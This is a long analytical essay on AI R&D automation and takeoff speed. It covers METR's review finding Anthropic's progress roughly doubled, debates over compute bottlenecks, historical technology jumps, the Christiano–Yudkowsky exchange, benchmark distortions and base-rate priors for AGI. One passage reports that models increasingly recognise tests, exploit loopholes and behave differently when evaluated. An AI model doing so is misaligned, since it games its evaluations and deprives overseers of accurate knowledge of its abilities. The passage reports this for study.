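*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimated r by comparing the growth of research effort in several areas of software with the improvements that followed. Eth and Davidson thought r could well be above 1, though the data were sparse and came partly from fields other than modern AI. A follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden guessed that once AI fully automated AI research, there would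 be about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. The range for r includes both a runaway loop and a rapid slowdown, so the historical data can't tell us which would happen.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI that does research adds labour but not chips. Whether the extra labour is enough for very fast progress depends on how well it can substitute for computing power. Suppose labour and computing power both start at 1, and research effort is their average. If AI then multiplies labour by 12, effort rises to 6.5. Now suppose research needs both, so effort equals 1/(0.5/labour + 0.5/computing power). The same increase in labour raises effort to only 1.85, and even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2.

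Some economists expect the supply of chips to limit AI research. They argue that if researchers have ten times as many ideas but no more chips to test them on, most of the extra ideas will have to wait. Others reply that good researchers choose better experiments, learn more from each one and find ways to run them with less computing power, so the same chips can support much more progress than they do now.

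Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labour and computing power were good substitutes. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, each was of little use without the other. With so few companies and such short histories, the answer depended on their assumption about experiments. METR obtained more informative data from inside a company that was already using AI heavily.

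### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the review involved about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews, and that METR took no payment.

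The 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's staff also judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the team disagreed internally.

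The figure depends heavily on the method, and Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain this gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 1.9 or 2.9 would mean that something important has changed.

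METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that these can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The acceleration added 0.9 times the earlier rate, so AI's share would be about 0.7, and without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing at around 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR also thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

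Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. So even the full evidence might not have settled the question.

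METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct published evidence on the question, but Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in the conclusion. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding makes a barrier in the next year less likely, but it provides little evidence about 2029.

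METR's tests of public models offer a partial check. Based on these tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. We would expect fast growth after an acceleration, but it could also come from a steady trend that was already fast.

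### Anthropic's reply

In a risk report in August, Anthropic said that its models did not yet double the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of Anthropic's report was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These numbers are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, even if a company's policy depends on it.

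Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because explaining the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

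His agreement is some evidence for METR's conclusions, since he has seen what Anthropic redacted, but it is not an independent check, because he and METR relied on the same internal data.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

Tom Davidson, who co-authored the estimates of r, sees METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

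He now thinks better models add much more to research labour than he had believed, but he is only slightly more optimistic about how much extra research effort improves models. He argues that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace through extra labour alone, which contradicts the view that progress can't speed up unless computing power grows faster. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, which he always found the more plausible version of the objection.

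Davidson's argument assumes that the growth of computing power did not accelerate. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR excluded only the computing power used for training. Anthropic may also have greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments, and would have had good reason to, since more productive researchers can make better use of extra chips. He calculates that if computing power for experiments grew to twice its trend level, this alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast, and he expects that this increase mattered about as much as the help from AI.

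If he is right, the case against a bottleneck is weaker than Davidson thinks. Anthropic would have sped up partly by using more of the input that was supposed to be scarce, and it could keep accelerating only by increasing the supply of that input even faster. METR looked for a bottleneck in computing power for experiments and found none, but one would not appear at a company that has just bought plenty of chips.

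Tadepalli also criticizes the evidence that AI has made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. In informal polls on Slack, staff who used the best internal model reported working about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. The Indian Express reported that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not necessarily make the company faster by the same amount.

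Tadepalli had earlier used a smaller, sevenfold speed-up to explain most of the acceleration, but he now rejects that figure too. Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim.

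OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies each researcher works only about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He suggests that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up because they remember their best bursts of work. For example, he wrote his first review of METR's findings in eight hours and might have needed a week without AI, but he does not work five times as fast in general.

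This is a good reason to distrust the 12-fold figure, but the OpenAI survey probably understates AI's contribution. It compared the best AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it omits any help researchers already got from the older model. The researchers also worked at a different company. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect to be slightly larger than the survey implies.

His figures also don't explain the whole acceleration. Multiplying 1.24 for experiments by 1.12 for AI labour gives about 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below its main estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. Either Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than 1.9, or AI helped more than Tadepalli thinks, or something else contributed. If METR is right, Greenblatt's prediction was also too low. According to thezvi, he had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

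Measures of output have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, who has tried to estimate the effect on researchers' productivity, points out that this need not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast, assuming nothing else changed.

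Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's best public model has caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, after being far behind six months earlier. If a lead in internal AI were now the main source of progress, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. He concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind, in which case the public rankings don't reliably show what each company can do.

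### From AI research to everything else

Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can double the pace of research while the loop still depends on people and new chips. Dramatic progress also does not require a self-sustaining loop. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

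AI researchers disagree about what would happen after AI research is fully automated. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The interviews took place just before the acceleration that METR measured, so some interviewees may have changed their minds since.

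Tadepalli thinks the largest gap is between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence. AI research has unusually good feedback because a researcher can change the code, run an experiment and get a score, which isn't possible in many other kinds of work. An AI that excelled at AI research might still lack the data to match the best lawyers or managers, and collecting that data could take years of real-world experience. METR studied progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, so its findings are no reason to revise one's view of this gap, although some forecasters shortened their timelines for superintelligence in response.

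Such a bottleneck could delay transformative AI even if AI research itself became very fast. But to rule out its early arrival, a sceptic would have to show that this faster research could not find ways to learn from less data or collect data more quickly. Tadepalli considers such a bottleneck plausible but says he has not thought about it enough to take a side.

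## Do AI capabilities improve in jumps?

Even if no known barrier prevents very fast AI progress, the historical record could still be a reason to think it unlikely. If AI has always improved steadily, and sudden leaps are rare in the history of technology, then AI is unlikely to make several years' worth of progress at once in the near future. The strength of this argument depends on how often such leaps have happened, and that count depends a good deal on how progress is measured.

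### Measuring a jump

The size of a jump is the gain above trend divided by the earlier yearly rate of improvement. Suppose an index of AI capability rises by 15 points a year, and a new model scores 6 points above the trend for its release date. The jump is 6/15 of a year, or about five months.

The size of a jump depends on the rate of progress it is compared with. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini 136.6 points in September 2024 and the full o1 model 142.7 points three months later. Epoch AI estimates that the best score had been rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. At 8 points a year, the index should have risen by 2 points in those three months, so o1 was 4 points above trend, a jump equal to nearly six months of progress. At 15 points a year, o1 was only 2 points above trend, which is under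 two months of progress.

Measurement error hides small jumps. The 90% interval for o1-mini is 5 points wide, which equals four months of progress at the later rate.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts (2015) investigated how common large jumps have been, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results for 38 technological trends. The researchers collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good examples and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They dropped many because they could not find data.

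For each new record, AI Impacts worked out how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, something that had been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years gives a jump of 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a burst that only makes up for a long stagnation doesn't count as a jump.

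The researchers found ten events that clearly jumped more than 100 years ahead of an established trend. Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one such jump. Five more events were clearly between ten and 100 years ahead of a trend. Another 48 might have been jumps, but the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to be sure.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since power had doubled twice in a thousand years and going from 2 to 4,500 takes another eleven doublings, or about 5,500 years. If we assume that explosives had improved by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the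 jump equals three million years of progress. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power, so there may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar.

Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump of roughly 350 years' progress in crossing speed. Yet the airspeed record had only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in crossing speed in 1957, and Grace thinks someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

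Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists understood their best theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.4 before. Jumps and changes in the rate of progress seem to coincide often. In 14 of the 15 trends where the rate changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

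The study can't show how often technologies in general jump ahead of trend, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts describes the result as a loose upper bound. The data are unreliable in places, and the size of a jump depends heavily on which curve a researcher fits to them. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates faster.

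The data still give some support to scepticism about sudden AI progress. Even in this hand-picked sample, the average trend had a clear 100-year jump about once in a thousand years, or a chance of about 1% per decade. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a program four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

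But ten years of progress is far too high a bar for AI. On an index that rises 15 points a year, that is 150 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5, released 14 months later, scores 150, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data. A jump of 60 points, or four years of progress, would be three times the gap between those models but still too small for AI Impacts' list.

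### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers who both worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic, have argued for years about whether it will arrive gradually. Christiano made the case for continuous progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky answered it section by section in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to build and almost as valuable. If a company could raise money for an AI able to take over the world, it could have raised half as much six months earlier for one that would transform the world without taking it over, and collected the profits in the meantime. He thinks most technologies that many people wanted have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

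He also proposed a test. If progress is continuous, world output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Economists call growth of 3% a year healthy for the world economy, while doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. Even Christiano's "slow takeoff" would therefore be far faster than any past growth in the world economy.

Yudkowsky argues that nearly identical technologies can have very different effects. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added little to known techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He expects the world economy to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends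 it, partly because regulation will keep weaker systems from having much effect. He accepts that people will be able to find a smooth curve afterwards but doubts that they will know in advance which curve to watch, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or run an economy, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness and will achieve partial versions of it along the way. Yudkowsky replies that this is a reason AI might develop differently, but doesn't show that it will. Human evolution still shows that a modest change to a brain can produce a huge range of abilities.

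Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that feedback loops don't change so gradually, and gives the example of a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 rounds, the number of neutrons has fallen by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and risen by about the same factor in the second.

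The example shows that a tiny change in an input can completely change the outcome. How suddenly the outcome changes depends on how long each round takes. Neutrons go through a round in a fraction of a second, but if a round of AI research took a week, growth of 0.1% per round would come to only 5% a year. A sharp break in AI progress would need either very short rounds or a large gain in each. This favours Christiano's view as long as research depends on training runs that last for weeks, and Yudkowsky's if AI finds improvements that don't need such runs.

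Continuous progress can still be alarmingly fast. Suppose that AI can do any human job, and that its output starts at 1% of human output and triples every year. If human output stays constant, AI output rises from 1% of it to 3%, 9%, 27%, 81% and 243% in five years. Total output grows by 2% in the first year, then by 6%, 17%, 43% and 90%. There is no jump, because AI output grows at the same rate throughout. This scenario also passes Christiano's test, since the first four-year doubling is complete about a year before the first one-year doubling is. But a government that first noticed at 6% growth would have little more than two years before AI produced more than all of humanity.

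Christiano is also less sure of continuity than his reputation suggests. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that output would double within one year without first doubling over four years. He later raised this to 40–50%, mostly for scenarios that only narrowly meet that condition. He puts the chance of anything like Yudkowsky's abrupt break at under 10%. Apart from one about the mathematics olympiad, the two struggled to find near-term predictions that would settle their disagreement, so it is mostly about how much warning the world will get.

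### Emergent abilities

For a while, language models seemed to provide direct evidence for jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as three-digit addition, smaller models of very different sizes all scored close to zero, while models above a certain size did much better. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

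Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps came from how the models were scored. In a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported cases used one of two scores that give no credit for an almost correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for close answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score.

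All-or-nothing scoring affects long tasks most. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. In the invented example below, the model's error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Task length at which it succeeds half the time |
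|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2 | 97.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 3 | 98.75% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 99.375% | 73% | 111 steps |

For the same model, accuracy per step rises by less each year, success on the 50-step task rises sharply from almost nothing, and the task length in the last column doubles steadily.

The leap in the middle is real. An employer who needs the whole task done can't use a model that finishes it once in 200 attempts, but can use one that finishes it most of the time, at least if the result is easy to check. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such leaps, like the one from aeroplanes to missiles, are often predictable for someone who tracks the right quantity. Their explanation may not cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance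 on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's general error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even under smoother scoring.

### Three yardsticks in 2026

By September 2026, how fast AI seemed to be improving depended heavily on the benchmark. Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. Humans can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best AI score was 0.5% when it launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

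This rise is steep but contains no large jump by the measure above. From March to July the best score rose by about 7.4 points a month, which would have brought it to about 40% by early September. Astra scored 22.5 points above that, a jump equal to three months of progress at the earlier rate. Percentages are also an awkward scale, because a model near zero can improve a great deal without gaining many points. The ratio of points scored to points missed roughly tripled each month from March to July and rose about 2.7-fold a month after that, so on this scale progress slowed slightly. Three scores in six months are too few to choose between the two scales.

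GPT-6 Astra hardly stands out on the Epoch index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Continuing at that rate from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025 would give 165 in September 2026, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167. That puts the model less than two months ahead of the trend, which is about the size of the measurement error.

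The index did start rising faster in 2024, when the yearly gain went from 8 points to 15. Epoch AI notes that this happened as reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year since. Epoch AI also cautions that its estimates for models before 2023 are very uncertain. The clearest break in the public record of general AI capability is therefore a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been about a year behind by mid-2026.

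Growth in METR's time horizons has also sped up. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR could put six years of models on one graph, from GPT-2 at two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 50 minutes, because it combined tasks that take a person seconds with tasks that take a day. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of companies' computing power and can't keep growing faster than the rest.

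METR's graph can't settle whether AI capabilities have recently jumped. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos reached that limit in the spring of 2026. A model with a horizon of 100 hours would be hard to tell apart from one with a horizon of 16 hours, though the difference is almost a year of progress at METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days.

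### How measurement distorts the picture

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize tested Astra a second time on the day of its release, with a set-up that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, and it scored 99.9%. The 37-point gap between the two set-ups is larger than the gain from Claude Opus 5 to Astra. ARC Prize compares the July score with Astra's 62.7% from the first set-up, so anyone who uses 99.9% instead will see a much bigger leap. The higher score is still valid, and it may be the better measure of what AI can do with good tools.

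Changing the test also changes the measured trend. When METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, equivalent to nearly three months of progress, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. Second Thoughts reports that they averaged 3.2 on a 16-point scale of messiness, on which writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The smooth curve is therefore weak evidence about how progress on messier work will go.

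Single benchmarks tend to exaggerate how sudden progress is. Their designers pick problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero, and once models reach the top, researchers move on to a harder test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Near the maximum score, benchmarks hide jumps instead. If a model already scores 99.9%, even a far more capable successor can gain at most 0.1 percentage points.

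Averaging many benchmarks hides jumps in individual skills. Suppose ten tests each go from 0% to 100% within a year, one after another. The average rises ten points a year for a decade, even though each skill improved abruptly. Unlike a simple average, the Epoch index estimates how hard each benchmark is, but it also combines skills that improve at different times, so it could keep rising steadily through a sudden gain in AI research or hacking.

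Models can also distort their own test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Exploiting loopholes inflates scores, and a model that behaves differently when tested may have abilities that testers miss. If someone discovered those abilities later, the discovery would look like a jump in capability.

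The public also sees only the models that companies release. If a company improves its best model by 15 points a year and releases one every eight months, outsiders see no change for eight months and then a 10-point jump. If it stops releasing its best models, outsiders see a plateau even though the company's models keep improving. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled relied partly on unreleased models, and nobody could have inferred it from the public Epoch index, which stayed close to its earlier trend. Anyone who uses that trend to rule out a sudden jump of several years' worth of progress is assuming that companies release their best models soon after building them.

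## How can one put a probability on something that has never happened?

AI has never transformed the world, so nobody can estimate the probability by counting past cases. Trends in test scores help only a little, because nobody knows what score would show that AI could do so. Forecasters still need a starting probability, and a common way to get one goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow.

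### From sunrises to AI

Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past n days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first morning every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Bayes' theorem then gives tomorrow's sunrise a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), a formula called the rule of succession. The result is the same as if the observer had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without, and then divided sunrises by days. Without those extra days, the division would give a 100% chance of another sunrise, which is absurd after only three mornings.

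*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI researchers usually date their field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2026 they will have gone 70 years without building AGI. The rule then gives a 1/72 chance that they build it in 2027 and about a 12% chance that they build it by the end of 2036.

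Davidson thinks the rule is far too optimistic. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which nobody familiar with ambitious research projects would have believed in 1956. Its estimates also depend on an arbitrary unit of time. Counting in months raises the chance for the first ten years to 99%, and counting in two-year periods lowers it to 83%.

He therefore starts with a smaller chance, 1/N, for the first year. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance for the next m years together is

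m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which implies that AGI had an even chance in 1956 of arriving within 299 years. After 70 years without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%.

Decades of failed attempts to build AGI, which sceptics often cite, are weak evidence in Davidson's framework. If N is 300, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, a drop of less than a fifth. Laplace's rule, which starts out more optimistic, would still give AGI a 12% chance in the next decade after those 70 years. To get far below that, a person must have expected, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take centuries. The weight given to the failures is also adjustable. When Davidson halved the weight of the starting assumption, the chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule, as of 2020, fell from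 20% to 11%. With N at 300, the same change lowered the estimate by less than one percentage point.

### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one attempt gives 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one attempt. He assumes that this total grows by 4.3% a year in a typical field, which makes about four attempts a year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, which makes more than ten. Faster growth also means more failed attempts in the past, but when the starting chance is low, those failures don't lower the estimate much. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. On the same assumptions, the 2.6% above becomes about 5%.

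He also tried using computing power to define a trial. Each trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop a single AI system. Computing power was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million by 2020, and his scenarios for the most expensive training run by 2036 ranged from $100 million to $100 billion. This method gave a central estimate of 15%. An expected spending boom raises the estimate, but if companies spend the money without building AGI, each 1% increase in computing power counts as another failure and lowers it.

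Davidson gave each of the three methods a weight of 30% and kept the last 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. The corresponding figure for 2060 was 13%, according to Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*. (Holden Karnofsky then co-led Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's work.)

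Davidson deliberately based these 2021 estimates on little information. He asked what a person should believe after going into isolation in 1956, knowing nothing about what AI systems could do and receiving one message a year about how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. Much of the evidence since then, including METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, is a reason to raise them.

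A more basic objection is that building AGI isn't a series of attempts. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's method, calls the framework useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic. To see how much it matters, he built models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. Success was much less likely in the early years, but after a few decades the yearly chances were within a factor of two of his original ones. Someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that there may be only one. This answers the commenter's objection to the model's structure, but it doesn't show how to choose N.

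### Which past cases count?

To choose N, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AGI to give a base rate. Every event belongs to many such sets. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had done so before, but forecasters could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. These events happen at different rates, and nothing in the data shows which reference class to use.

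Davidson used several reference classes for AGI. The right-hand column below puts his figures into the formula with 70 failed years.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| The same, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
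| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 4.8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most relevant class, but he compiled his list of 11 from scientific fields that had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such efforts fail. The data are best for mathematical conjectures, which are the least like AGI. He describes all of these arguments as fairly weak and says that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

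The same history can also give very different rates. Davidson assumes that two technological developments have transformed society so far. Two in the roughly 10,000 years since civilisation began is a rate of 0.2% per decade. But technology changes far more in a modern decade than in an ancient one. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, he gets the 1/130 in the table, which is over 7% for the first decade. The weighted rate is more sensible, and more than 30 times as high.

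Failed predictions about AI are another possible reference class. If there have been ten waves of false promises, Laplace's rule gives the next wave a 1 in 12 chance of success. With only one past wave, the rule gives 1 in 3, mostly because it starts at 1 in 2 before any evidence. Karnofsky argues that the lower count is closer to the truth. He cites an Open Philanthropy review, which found that predictions of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect afterward. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

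Past economic growth also supports contradictory forecasts. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for over two centuries, which suggests that growth of 30% a year is very unlikely in the next decade. But over thousands of years, growth has mostly accelerated. Another Open Philanthropy analysis extrapolated that longer trend and projected that growth would become explosive between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky warns against putting too much weight on this projection.

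Most of these starting points are below the 5% break-even point for arrival by the end of 2031 that applies to the ministry in the first section. With N at 300, the formula gives 1.3% for those five years, or about 2.6% if we count research effort instead of years. Someone who knew only this could leave early arrival out of the ministry's plans, so the case for including it has to come from evidence about AI itself.

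### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

People often react to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such a wild claim needs extremely good arguments. Karnofsky had this reaction himself and tried to work out what justifies it. He thinks people usually have in mind some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder may say that her start-up will be the next Google, but almost none of the huge number of start-ups do that well, so she has to explain what makes hers different.

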